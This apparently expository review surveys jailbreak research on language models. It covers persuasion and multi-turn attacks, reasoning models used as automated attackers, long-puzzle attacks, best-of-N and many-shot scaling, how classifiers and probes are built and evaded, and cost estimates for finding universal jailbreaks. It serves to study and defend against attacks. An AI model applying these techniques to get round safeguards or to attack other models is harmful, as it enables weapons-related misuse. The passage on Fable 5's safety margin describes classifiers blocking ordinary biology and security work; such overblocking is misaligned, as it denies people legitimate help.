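Jailbreak experiments often compare an attack with a bare request. If the attack works better, the reason may be the idea behind it or the longer prompt and added context. Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026) separated these explanations in *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*. They wrote prompts based on seven principles of persuasion from social psychology, such as authority and shared identity, and paired each with a control prompt of similar length and tone that left the principle out.

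The team, based mainly at the Wharton School, asked Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash how to make six regulated drugs or drug ingredients. They ran 500 conversations for each combination of model, substance, persuasion principle and prompt type, or 126,000 in all. Persuasion raised compliance from 35.3% to 51.3%. Compliance rose in all 21 combinations of model and principle, and the increase was statistically significant in 19.

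The size of the effect varied widely. Getting the model to agree to an easier, related request first raised compliance from 47% to 83%, but praise raised it only from 19% to 26%. The results also depended on how the researchers worded each principle, and the researchers warn against using them to rank the principles. In one test, an appeal to shared identity raised Claude Haiku 4.5's compliance from 6% to 66%, according to Knowledge at Wharton, the school's own publication.

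Meincke and colleagues chose substances for which the models sometimes complied and sometimes refused, because the effect of persuasion is hard to detect when the answer is always the same. These percentages therefore do not measure how often the models help people make drugs in general. Persuasion might have much less effect on a request that models almost always refuse, such as one about a nerve agent.

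A year earlier, a smaller experiment by Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2025), *Call Me A Jerk*, had raised GPT-4o mini's compliance from 33.4% to 72.1%. The newer models are probably harder to persuade, and their reasoning traces sometimes contained remarks that the user was flattering them. But the earlier experiment also included an easier request, to insult the user, so better training may not explain the whole difference.

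### Longer conversations

An attacker who gets a refusal can rephrase the request, ask for part of it or come back to the subject later. Most standard benchmarks don't test this, because they use one prompt per test and grade only the answer to it. In *Proprietary Problems*, a report from the technology company Cisco, Conley and Chang (2026) tested 15 closed models with both single prompts and longer conversations. They sent each model 2,006 single prompts, 30,090 in total, and made 6,986 attacks over several turns.

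Success rates ranged from 2.19% to 64.91% for single prompts and from 7.89% to 88.30% for multi-turn attacks. Some of the models changed places almost completely:

| Model | Single-turn success | Multi-turn success |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, with reasoning | 23.98% | 43.47% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% |
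| Grok 4.1 Fast, without reasoning | 34.15% | 88.30% |
| Nova Micro | 64.91% | 30.85% |

Amazon's Nova 2 Lite and the version of xAI's Grok without reasoning look equally vulnerable to single prompts, but they are at opposite ends of the range for multi-turn attacks.

Conley and Chang do not establish what caused these changes, but there are at least two plausible causes. One is that conversations, unlike single prompts, test whether a model keeps refusing when the user reacts to its refusals and approaches the subject gradually. The other is that the two tests used different attacks. Single-turn failures were concentrated in a few techniques, and the most effective, a form of impersonation, worked 37.5% of the time across all the models. A model vulnerable to such techniques could do badly on single prompts and still keep refusing in conversation. Because the researchers changed both the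 attacks and the number of turns, their figures cannot show how much each mattered.

The choice of multi-turn strategy made less difference on average than the choice of model. Across the models tested, the five main strategies succeeded between 20% and 30% of the time, but each strategy's success rate differed by about 80 to 90 percentage points between the most and least vulnerable models. The prompts were deliberately difficult, so these rates do not estimate how often ordinary users get harmful answers.

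Young (2025), in *Replicating TEMPEST at Scale*, tested whether very large models resist multi-turn attacks better than small ones. TEMPEST is a program in which one model attacks another through several conversations at once. A grader rates how harmful each reply is, and the program continues only the promising conversations. Young ran it against ten models with 12 billion to a trillion parameters, using the same 100 harmful requests for each.

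The program succeeded on 839 of the 1,000 combinations of model and request. It succeeded on 96% to 100% of the requests for six models, including the smallest, Gemma 3 12B, and the trillion-parameter Kimi K2. Model size was not significantly related to resistance. The most resistant model was Kimi K2 Thinking, a reasoning version of Kimi K2, on which the program succeeded for 42% of the requests.

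Young's grader, DeepSeek V3.1, was also the attacker and one of the ten targets. On a sample of 500 conversations, it agreed with an independent safety classifier 78.8% of the time, and when they disagreed, DeepSeek was more often the one that labeled the answer harmful. The reported success rates are therefore probably somewhat too high. The attacker also sent 8,038 queries to GPT-OSS 20B, which complied with 78% of the requests, but only 2,804 to Kimi K2 Thinking. Some of the difference in success rates between these two models could be due to how long the attacker kept trying.

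### Models as attackers

TEMPEST needs a purpose-built program to manage its conversations. Hagendorff and colleagues asked whether a reasoning model could manage such conversations with only a page of instructions. They gave four reasoning models a harmful goal and advice on persuasion and on handling refusals, then left each to talk to nine target models for ten turns. The 70 goals they used produced 25,200 messages to the targets.

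The researchers report an overall success rate of 97.14%, meaning that for 68 of the 70 goals, at least one of the 36 pairings of attacker and target produced an answer with the highest harm score. This is not the success rate of a typical attack. With all four attackers combined, Claude Sonnet 4 gave an answer with the highest harm score for 2.86% of the goals (two of the 70), GPT-4o for 61.43% and DeepSeek-V3 for 90%. The survey *Jailbreaking and Mitigation of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2024) repeats the 97.14% as an overall success rate without explaining how the researchers counted successes.

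The attacking models differed as much as the target models. DeepSeek-R1 reached the top score against at least one target for 90% of the goals, while Qwen3 235B did so for only 12.86%. Qwen3 often revealed its strategy to the target, or mixed up its role and acted to prevent the jailbreak. DeepSeek-R1 sometimes identified its attack as successful and then refused to continue, so an attacking model's own refusal training can interfere with its attacks.

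Two control experiments support the claim that the conversations caused the harmful answers. When Hagendorff and colleagues put the requests to the targets directly, even DeepSeek-V3, the least resistant target, gave top-scoring answers to only 4.28%. When they used DeepSeek-V3 as the attacker on a random subset of goals, only four of 900 answers reached the top score. They conclude that the attacker's reasoning ability is essential. Young's results suggest the narrower conclusion that a weaker attacker may need more outside structure, because a newer DeepSeek model attacked very successfully when a program organised its search.

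The attacking model doesn't have to be large either. According to the same survey, researchers in 2025 trained models of only about one billion parameters to jailbreak much bigger ones. Human skill still goes into these systems. Hagendorff and colleagues found that a brief order to jailbreak the target did not seem to work alone, and that the attackers mostly used the persuasive strategies suggested in their instructions. A novice using such a system would therefore rely on its designer's skill.

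### Longer reasoning

Both Young and the Cisco researchers found that models with reasoning resisted attacks better. The attack success rate against Grok 4.1 Fast fell from 88.30% to 43.47% with reasoning on, and the reasoning version of Kimi K2 complied with 42% of requests, compared with 97% for the version without reasoning. Moonshot AI released the two Kimi models separately, so differences in their training may explain part of that gap.

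Zhao and colleagues found the opposite when they made the reasoning itself longer. In a pilot experiment, they gave 100 harmful requests to s1-32B, an open-weight reasoning model with 32 billion parameters. It complied with 27% when they cut its reasoning to a short placeholder, 51% when it reasoned as usual and 80% when the prompt encouraged it to reason for longer. These figures became well known, partly through the Fortune article *AI reasoning models that can 'think' are more vulnerable to jailbreak attacks* (Nolan, 2025), which does not mention that they come from one fairly small model.

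The main experiment used an attack that makes the target model work through a long, harmless puzzle before it reaches the harmful request. On 100 requests, the attack succeeded 99% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro, 94% against both o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4, and 100% against Grok 3 Mini. Three earlier attacks designed for reasoning models succeeded between 5% and 22% of the time against Claude. In open-weight models, the internal activity associated with refusal weakened as the harmless reasoning grew longer.

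But the length of the reasoning cannot be the whole explanation. Zhao and colleagues also attacked GPT-5 mini at three reasoning-effort settings, with 50 requests at each. From the lowest setting to the highest, the attack succeeded 36, 38 and 34 times (72%, 76% and 68%), which shows no steady trend.

The content of the reasoning may matter more than its length. Reasoning about what the user wants can expose an attack, but if the prompt makes the model reason about a puzzle instead, the harmful request becomes a small part of a long text. Young similarly explains the conflicting results in earlier research, where reasoning tended to help against general attacks but hurt against attacks designed to exploit it.

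### Repeated attempts

A jailbreak that usually fails can still be useful to someone who can keep trying. If each try succeeds with probability p and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in n tries is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each independent try has a 1% chance of success, the chance that 100 in a row fail is 0.99^100, or about 37%. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore about 63%. With 300 tries, it rises to about 95%.

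The same calculation helps explain the 97.14% that Hagendorff and colleagues reported. Each goal had 36 chances to succeed, one for each pairing of attacker and target. If the pairings had been independent and equally effective, a success rate of about 9% per conversation would have produced that figure. The pairings were far from equally effective, since one attacker and one target accounted for many of the failures.

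Real attempts are rarely independent, and sending the same prompt again often achieves little. Dhahbi and Thimmaraju ran each of 309 combinations of prompt, technique and model ten times. In 49% of the combinations, all ten answers received the same grade on a four-level scale, and in 92% the grades differed by no more than one level. The wording of the answers changed from run to run, but the decision to refuse mostly stayed the same. An attacker who wants a different result usually has to change the prompt.

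Requests also differ in difficulty, which makes the average misleading. Suppose half of a set of requests can never succeed and the other half succeed on 2% of tries. The average is still 1% per try, but after 100 tries only about 43% of requests have been answered, compared with 63% if every request had a 1% chance per try. More tries would bring the share closer to 50% but never above it.

In 2024, researchers measured how success grows with very large numbers of tries. John Hughes, Sara Price and colleagues, in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, sent models the same request again and again with small random changes to the text. With 10,000 tries per request, they got harmful answers to 89% of requests from GPT-4o and 78% from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The attack success rate (ASR) approximately followed a power law:

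−log(ASR) = a × N⁻ᵇ

N is the number of tries, and a and b are constants fitted to each model. If b is 0.3, ten times as many tries cut −log(ASR) in half, which is the same as taking the square root of the success rate. An attack that succeeds on 40% of requests after 100 tries would then succeed on about 63% after 1,000 and 80% after 10,000. The success rate rises more slowly than the formula for independent tries predicts, as one would expect when the easy requests succeed first and the hard ones remain. A developer can also use the curve to estimate, from a few hundred tries, how often an attacker would succeed with thousands, provided that the curve keeps its shape.

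In *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, from the same year, Cem Anil, Esin Durmus and colleagues found a second power law, this one for the number of examples within a single prompt. They filled a prompt with up to 256 invented exchanges in which an assistant answered harmful questions. As they added examples, the model became more likely to answer the real question at the end, and the negative logarithm of that probability fell along a power law. Ordinary safety training increased the number of examples an attacker needed but did not change how quickly additional ones took effect. The formula for independent tries does not apply here, because the examples work together on a single answer.

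The chance of success also changes from one try to the next, because attackers and companies both learn from earlier tries. TEMPEST and the reasoning models base their next message on the last refusal, so a later try can have a better chance than the first. But a company that notices a series of suspicious requests can block the method or close the account, which reduces the chance of success to zero.

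### From a harmful answer to actual harm

Few of these experiments tested the defenses a company can put around a deployed chatbot. Conley and Chang tested models without a product's system prompts and content filters, and Hagendorff and colleagues gave each target only a one-line system prompt. Young accessed most of the models through a cloud service and could not tell whether their owners had added filters there. None of the experiments included account monitoring, which is designed to detect thousands of harmful requests from one customer. The same attacks would therefore probably succeed less often against a well-protected product.

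Laboratory success rates can also be too low, because a fixed set of prompts does not adapt the way a skilled person does. Young cites earlier research in which people holding multi-turn conversations succeeded on more than 70% of a benchmark's requests, while automated single-turn attacks succeeded on less than 10%.

Even a correct attack success rate measures how often a model complies, not how much its answers would help someone cause harm. Hagendorff and colleagues reserved their highest score for detailed instructions that a layperson could follow, but they could check the accuracy of only some answers, and they acknowledge that others may have been made up. Meincke and colleagues counted an answer as full compliance if it described a substantive way to make the drug, with details such as quantities and temperatures, but they did not test whether the method would work in a laboratory.

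The safest requests for researchers to use are also among the least informative about uplift. Souly and colleagues chose 313 questions that anyone with internet access could answer well within an hour, so that publishing a model's answers would not endanger anyone. An attack that succeeds on all of them shows that the model's refusals are weak, but it gives the attacker little that an hour of searching would not. To measure uplift, researchers would have to give people a difficult task and compare those who used the jailbroken model with those who had only other tools.

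## Red-team tests of complete products, and what a jailbreak costs

Red-teamers who test complete products have to get past the company's classifiers as well as the model's refusal training. Nearly every attempt fails against the best-protected products, so red-teamers usually look for a universal jailbreak and report how many hours or dollars it took to find.

### How classifiers work

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's method for building classifiers, which starts from a written list of rules, called a constitution, about what to allow and what to block. In chemistry, for instance, the rules allow explanations of household chemicals and block help with purifying restricted ones. Without the rules about what to allow, the classifier blocks too many harmless requests.

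Anthropic then has a helpful-only language model turn the rules into training examples by writing requests in every category, along with answers. Other programs translate and paraphrase these examples or wrap them in known jailbreaks, and a model generates new attacks to add to the collection. Training the classifier on many forms of the same forbidden content is a direct response to mismatched generalisation, the fault that Wei and colleagues identified in refusal training. If a new kind of misuse appears, the company can edit the rules and generate new examples instead of collecting them by hand.

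The 2025 system used two classifiers, both language models that Anthropic had retrained for the task. The input classifier checked the prompt. The output classifier checked the answer as the chatbot wrote it, estimating after every token the probability that the complete answer would be harmful. If the estimate passed a threshold, the system cut the answer off. Screening the text as it streamed let users start reading at once, but the system couldn't take back words they had already seen. In Anthropic's first test, a programming error let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer, and one apparent universal jailbreak depended on that error.

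### The first tests

Anthropic first tested a prototype that guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Through HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties, it invited 405 people to attack the system and offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that got answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. About 183 people actively took part, for an estimated 4,720 hours. An answer counted if it had at least half the relevant detail of an answer from an unguarded model. Participants submitted 113 reports, none of which met this standard on all ten questions. When Sharma and colleagues required about as much detail as the unguarded model gave, no participant succeeded on more than six questions, even with all of that person's reports combined.

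The prototype was far too strict to sell because it refused about 44% of the traffic on claude.ai. The participants' best results also came partly from weaknesses in the grading. Some participants reworded a question until it sounded harmless, and others got the model to write answers so long that they earned marks for general information. Sharma and colleagues think many of these answers would have been much less useful than their scores suggest.

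They then built a cheaper version of the classifiers with a longer list of permitted subjects and tested it on thousands of computer-generated jailbreaks about chemical weapons. The classifiers cut the share of attempts that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%. Refusals of ordinary traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant in a sample of 5,000 conversations, although the increase was more noticeable for chemistry questions. The classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

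People did better than the computer-generated attacks. In February 2025 Anthropic opened a guarded version of Claude to the public for a week, with eight questions about chemical weapons. According to Anthropic's post *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on it. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days. Four people or teams did so in the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000. They had help that a criminal would not have, because an automatic grader told them at once whether an answer was good enough and Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week. Even so, people who could learn from their failures broke, within a week, a system that had blocked over 95% of a fixed set of attacks.

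A partial jailbreak may still be of little use to someone who needs help at every stage of a long process. Sharma and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model. Their most successful participant succeeded on six of ten questions, so the model assumes a 60% chance of a detailed answer at each step. If making a weapon took ten steps, the chance of getting detailed answers for all ten would be 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. The model treats the steps as independent and equally hard, which real steps are not. A determined person could also fill some of the gaps from textbooks or another chatbot.

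### Cheaper and stronger classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two weaknesses that Anthropic found in the 2025 design after more testing. Attackers could scatter a request through harmless text and have the model reassemble it, or have the model answer in code words defined only in the prompt. The output classifier missed the code words because it checked answers without the prompt.

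These tricks also made the model less capable. On a test of advanced science questions, the accuracy of Claude Opus 4 fell from 74.2% to 49% under one such attack and 32.3% under another. Cunningham and colleagues find this little reassurance, because the large difference between the two attacks suggests that attackers could find methods that weaken the model even less.

Their first remedy was an "exchange classifier", which reads the answer together with the prompt. It was harder to fool but cost 50% more to run than the old pair. To reduce the cost, they added a smaller classifier that screened all the traffic first and passed on only what looked suspicious. This first stage can be oversensitive because a false alarm there leads to a second check, not a refusal.

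The final version replaces the first stage with a probe, a very simple classifier that works on the chatbot's own activations:

score = w · a + b

Here a is the list of activations at the current token, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a constant. Training sets w and b so that the score is high when the exchange is harmful. The probe adds almost no computation because the model has to compute the activations anyway. For an open-weight model with 27 billion parameters, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate classifier of 4 billion parameters. They average the scores over neighbouring tokens so that a single mistakenly high score doesn't cut off a harmless answer.

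In the version for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier, and the system combined their scores with nearly equal weight. The combination works better than either alone because the probe and the classifier make different mistakes.

Cunningham and colleagues compared the four designs by cost, by refusals and by the number of "high-risk vulnerabilities", meaning attacks that got reasonably detailed answers to more than five of eight questions about weapons:

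| Design | Computing cost (2025 design = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities per million queries | Share of traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The cost fell sharply, and Anthropic puts the final system's overhead at roughly 1% of the cost of running Claude Opus 4. The gain in resistance is less certain because the counts are small. Red-teamers found 13 vulnerabilities in the first design and one in the last, which they tested for 1,736 hours with about 198,000 queries. At the first design's rate, they would have expected three to four in that many queries, and would by chance have found one or none about 12% of the time. Anthropic also changed the questions and the payments between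 rounds. When it says refusals fell by 87%, it is comparing the final system with the 0.38% in the 2025 paper, whereas the table shows a fall of about a third.

None of the bounty hunters found a universal jailbreak for the final system. But automated attacks on classifiers have succeeded, including some by experts outside the bounty programme who put substantial effort into breaking the two-classifier design.

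### The safety margin

A classifier's threshold determines how many harmless requests it blocks, and when nearly all requests are harmless, even a tiny error rate means many are wrongly blocked. Suppose that one request in 100,000 is harmful, and that a classifier blocks 95% of the harmful ones and 0.05% of the rest. Out of a million requests, it would block nine or ten harmful ones and about 500 harmless ones. Lowering the threshold would block more of the harmful requests, but also many more harmless ones.

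Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, so that a request has to look clearly safe to get through. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) calls these extra blocked requests a safety margin and explains that the company made the margin much larger for Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, than for any earlier model. Someone who pushes a request slightly past the classifier then usually gets a response from within the margin, which is unlikely to do any damage, rather than dangerous help. Anthropic classed all the jailbreaks of Fable 5 reported by the end of June 2026 as minor ones of this kind, including the one that led to the model's temporary suspension.

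The margin affects people doing ordinary cybersecurity work. Fable 5's classifiers are meant to block penetration testing, in which a company pays someone to attack its own network. Anthropic cannot yet reliably tell who is asking and with what authority. The classifiers also block much of the lower-risk work, such as scanning publicly accessible systems or finding software flaws that other models can already find. They should allow debugging and malware analysis.

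At launch, the margin in biology was so wide that Anthropic blocked Fable 5 from answering almost all biology queries and passed them to a weaker model. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* judged Fable 5's filters almost certainly stricter than those of any other leading model. In August, with advice from experts, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe permitted uses in much more detail, then retrained the classifier. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that this cut the number of biology queries passed to the weaker model by about 85%, while the classifier still generally caught harmful requests.

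Many of the earlier false positives therefore came from broad rules that the company could refine, and were not necessary for safety. Others are harder to remove. Fable 5 still hands over questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design, so it is unsuitable for professional drug development. Vaccine researchers sometimes have to grow the pathogen they want to prevent, and a classifier cannot determine their intent from the request alone.

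### FAR.AI's comparison of four companies

Anthropic's tests compare its own systems. In July 2026 FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group in Berkeley, completed a test of four companies' leading models against the same set of attacks. For *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), Timm, Struppek and colleagues collected 67 known jailbreak techniques, mostly from research papers, code repositories and online forums. Of these, 23 can carry a harmful request by themselves, and the other 44 strengthen an attack, disguise its text or follow up on the model's first answer. The researchers adapted most of them instead of copying them, because companies block widely circulated prompts.

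The techniques can combine in more than 100 million ways. Timm and colleagues drew 1,000 combinations at random, and one experienced red-teamer built another 500. The study used 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half were openly malicious, and the rest were technical requests, reviewed by outside experts, in which the harm lay in the information requested rather than in any stated purpose.

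Running every combination on every request would have cost too much, so Timm and colleagues tested them in three stages. They first tried each combination on eight requests per domain and kept it for that domain if it worked on at least four. They then tried the remaining combinations on 24 further requests, and ran those that worked on at least half of these on the full set of 72. They called a jailbreak universal if it worked on at least 75% of the full set in one or more domains.

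| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-guided combinations | Average spending per random jailbreak found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | none found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | none found |

Two slightly older models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, also had no universal jailbreaks.

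The four leading models looked similar before the attacks. When the researchers sent each of the 360 requests ten times without a jailbreak, Claude Fable 5 never complied, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro each complied at least once with one request, and Grok 4.5 complied at least once with 15. A company that tested its model only with plain requests would have seen little of the difference between Gemini and GPT under attack.

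When an experienced red-teamer chose the combinations of techniques, instead of having them picked at random, the share that worked rose from 6.3% to 77% for Grok and from 1.8% to 46% for Gemini. The red-teamer mostly left out techniques that rarely help and reused those that do. These combinations did best in the same domains as the random ones, so they seem to have exploited the same weaknesses more efficiently. A novice with a short list of effective techniques could presumably get much of the same advantage.

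An automatic grader judged the answers, and its errors probably made the weaker products look safer than they are. Members of FAR.AI's red team labelled 600 answers by hand to check it. The grader counted 2.3% of failed attempts as successes, far too few to lift a poor jailbreak over a 75% threshold. But it missed 23.6% of the real successes. If those misses were evenly spread, a jailbreak that worked on 95% of requests would score about 73% and not be counted.

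This matters most in biology, where random search found no universal jailbreaks for any of the four models and the grader missed a third of the real successes. If the misses were evenly spread, a perfect jailbreak would score only about 67% there. The misses can't have been entirely even, since ten expert-guided jailbreaks of an earlier model, Grok 4.3, passed the threshold in biology. There is also good evidence that biology has better protection. Both Grok and Gemini blocked more than 80% of the plain biology requests before the model began to answer, while Gemini blocked none of those about explosives or hacking.

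### How to put a price on a jailbreak

Timm and colleagues calculated the $58 and $278 averages by dividing what they spent attacking each model by the number of universal jailbreaks they found. Total spending works out to about $3,650 for Grok and $5,000 for Gemini. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), describes $58 as enough to get harmful information from Grok in every domain tested. The full results are narrower, because the randomly found jailbreaks tended to be universal in only one domain, and none was universal in biology.

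An attacker needs only one good jailbreak, and has to make sure that it is reliable. The researchers therefore also estimated what a careful attacker would spend on finding and confirming one in a given domain:

cost = c × [8 + s × (103 − 8)] × (N / W) × R

The average price of one attempt is c. The attacker tries each combination on eight requests and, if it works on at least half of them, tests it on 95 more. A share s of the combinations reach this second test. The 103 requests are enough for an 80% chance of confirming a jailbreak that works 85% of the time, with at most a 5% chance of accepting one that works only 75% of the time. If N is the number of combinations and W is the number expected to pass both tests, the attacker tries roughly N / W combinations to find one that passes.

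Suppose an attempt costs ten cents, 10% of combinations pass the first test, and 5% would pass both. On average, the attacker makes 8 + 0.1 × 95 = 17.5 attempts per combination and goes through 20 combinations. The cost is $0.10 × 17.5 × 20, or $35, before the last factor.

R corrects for redundancy. Ten working jailbreaks might be ten separate weaknesses or ten versions of the same one. For each pair, Timm and colleagues divide the number of techniques that both use by the number that either uses, leaving out any technique common to every combination. If n jailbreaks are equally reliable and this overlap averages ρ, then:

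R = 1 + (n − 1) × ρ

For ten jailbreaks, R ranges from 1 if they share no techniques to 10 if they all use exactly the same ones. With an average overlap of a quarter, R is 3.25, and the $35 in the example becomes about $114.

The correction is open to question, because someone who draws combinations at random from this collection will, on average, find a working one equally quickly whether or not the successes resemble one another. R is more a measure of how many different weaknesses a product has. That number matters if the attacker doesn't know the technique the successes share, or if the company learns to block it.

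With the correction, the estimates for each domain are:

| Model | Chemical | Radiological and nuclear | Explosives | Cyber | Biological |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $102 | $136 | $164 | $206 | over $14,200 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $307 | $393 | $316 | $581 | over $14,200 |
| Claude Fable 5 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |

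The dollar amounts depend heavily on the attacker's method. Without the cheap first test, the estimates outside biology rise to $719–$954 for Grok and $1,900–$6,200 for Gemini. The order of the models stayed the same under every setting the researchers tried.

Where Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreak, they could only set a lower bound on how many combinations an attacker would have to try. If a share p of all possible combinations were universal jailbreaks, the chance of drawing 1,000 at random and finding none would be (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.3%. Some combinations may still work after 1,000 failures, but one can say with 95% confidence that at most about one in 330 does, a result statisticians call the rule of three. An attacker would then have to try at least about 330 combinations on average to find one.

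A lucky attacker could find a working combination much sooner. Even if only 0.3% of combinations worked, the chance of finding one among the first 100 would be 26%. The researchers give the same bound of $14,200 wherever they found nothing, although their formula depends on each model's prices. The bound is better read as the limit of what the test could detect than as an estimate of how strong Claude, GPT or the biology safeguards of the other two are.

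### What the FAR.AI test left out

The test covered only fixed attacks. Timm and colleagues excluded adaptive attacks, which revise a prompt in light of the model's responses until it works, because running them on so many combinations would have been too expensive. They acknowledge that adaptive attacks can be particularly effective against the best-protected models, where fixed attacks stop making progress. Adaptive attacks are therefore most likely to change the results for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

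The cost estimate covers only the attempts and assumes that the attacker already has FAR.AI's tools. It leaves out the attacker's time and the chance that a company will notice the traffic and close the account. The researchers also did not check whether the models' answers were accurate. They cite recent research in which jailbreaks no longer made the most capable models less useful, but a product could still give instructions that sound confident but are wrong.

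FAR.AI used the same attacks to define a Minimal Standard for Safeguards. Its first version requires companies to protect their models well enough that no known or easily found variant of these attacks reliably gets practical help with hacking or mass-casualty weapons. FAR.AI recommends defences that some companies already use, including separate filters for inputs and outputs and monitors that read the model's reasoning or activations. It says that a model that fails the standard lacks protection that competitors already have, and that passing does not rule out vulnerability to other attacks.

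### Expert time

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models, measures resistance by how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak. The experts can adapt their attacks as they go, so these tests cover much of what FAR.AI left out. According to the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, they found universal jailbreaks in every system they tested. The answers they obtained were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards.

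But the time they needed to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse rose from ten minutes to more than seven hours between two systems released six months apart. A jailbreak that was already public worked on the first system, while the second required a new one. The institute expects that a novice would take far longer.

The times also depended on the subject and the company. Xander Davies, who works on the institute's tests, reported in his talk *State of Jailbreaks* that one model took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse but only about ten minutes for other harmful subjects (Davies, 2025). Among recent models from different companies, some took about 30 minutes and others about five hours. Davies called time a "pretty rough metric". It depends on who the experts are and what they already know, and a few pairs of models cannot establish an industry trend.

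More capable models were not much harder to break. In a public competition that the institute ran with the security company Gray Swan, a model's score on advanced science questions accounted for less than 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attacks (R² = 0.097). The institute attributes most of the progress to the effort companies put into defences. That fits FAR.AI's results, where Grok 4.5 had none of the biological jailbreaks found in Grok 4.3 but had at least as many jailbreaks as Grok 4.3 in every other domain.

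In a later test, according to The Decoder, the institute's experts needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5. It worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI had supplied, including tasks with several steps. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but the institute could not verify how well the final configuration worked. FAR.AI later tried 1,500 combinations on GPT-5.5 and found no universal jailbreak in any domain. OpenAI's updates may explain some of the difference, and so may the experts' ability to adapt their attacks. Even at $500 an hour, six hours of an expert's time would cost $3,000, well below FAR.AI's bound.

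### Whether a higher cost amounts to security

Anthropic doesn't expect to prevent every jailbreak, so it aims to make them "very costly" to produce and to find the serious ones before criminals do. Its ongoing *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* pays outsiders for universal jailbreaks. Some specialists have become more hopeful about this approach. The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* introduces Adam Gleave, FAR.AI's chief executive, as someone who until recently was fairly pessimistic about defending models against people determined to cause harm.

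The main objection is that somebody has to find a universal jailbreak only once. If an expert spends seven hours finding one and then publishes it, everyone else can use it without repeating the work until the company blocks it. The institute's testers used a published jailbreak to break one system in ten minutes. Making jailbreaks expensive or slow to find therefore protects a system only to the extent that they stay secret or the company responds quickly, and neither FAR.AI's dollar figures nor the institute's hours measure those things. Anthropic's draft scale for rating jailbreaks partly accounts for this by giving techniques that are already public the highest score for discoverability.

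Whether the money and work needed for a jailbreak deter an attacker also depends on the attacker's resources. A bill of $14,000 or a week of skilled work might stop a lone novice, particularly one who could not tell whether the answers were right, but would hardly deter a government. Anthropic cites an American intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain offensive biological or chemical weapons programmes. Attackers with less money can look for a product that is cheaper to jailbreak.

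The UK AI Security Institute gives a more limited reason to make jailbreaks harder. Building a model with any given ability gets steadily cheaper, so people will eventually be able to get that ability from a model without safeguards. Strong safeguards on the leading products can delay this, creating an "adaptation buffer" in which governments and companies can prepare, for example by strengthening their defences. Davies expects attackers to keep improving too, and said in December 2025 that defenders were still "a long way from cracking it" against dedicated adversaries.

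## Covert tests, incidents and the suspension of Claude Fable 5

FAR.AI and the UK AI Security Institute use experienced red-teamers, who already know many jailbreaks. In spring 2026, the United States Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, ran a test closer to what a determined amateur might try. Its staff opened ordinary accounts without telling the companies and asked four chatbots for help with terrorist attacks.

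### GAO's covert tests

Senator Maggie Hassan asked GAO how people could misuse commercial AI to threaten national security and cause economic harm. After consulting experts, GAO chose two scenarios: a homemade bomb intended to kill many people, and an attack on the electrical grid intended to damage the economy. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, released on 18 November 2026, reports the results for ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, the most used platforms at the time. GAO assigned each platform to a scenario at random and tested it once, according to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026). GAO labelled the results with letters instead of platform names, so readers cannot use them to rank the companies.

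*AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the procedure in more detail. The testers posed as ordinary people with limited knowledge of AI. They first tried prewritten prompts from government, nonprofit and academic sources, which failed on all four platforms. They then improvised, basing each message on the previous answer. GAO planned to end each test when the platform gave potentially feasible information, or after 24 working hours without any. All four platforms gave such information in under 12 hours. GAO attributes this to "common safeguard-bypassing techniques", which it did not publish.

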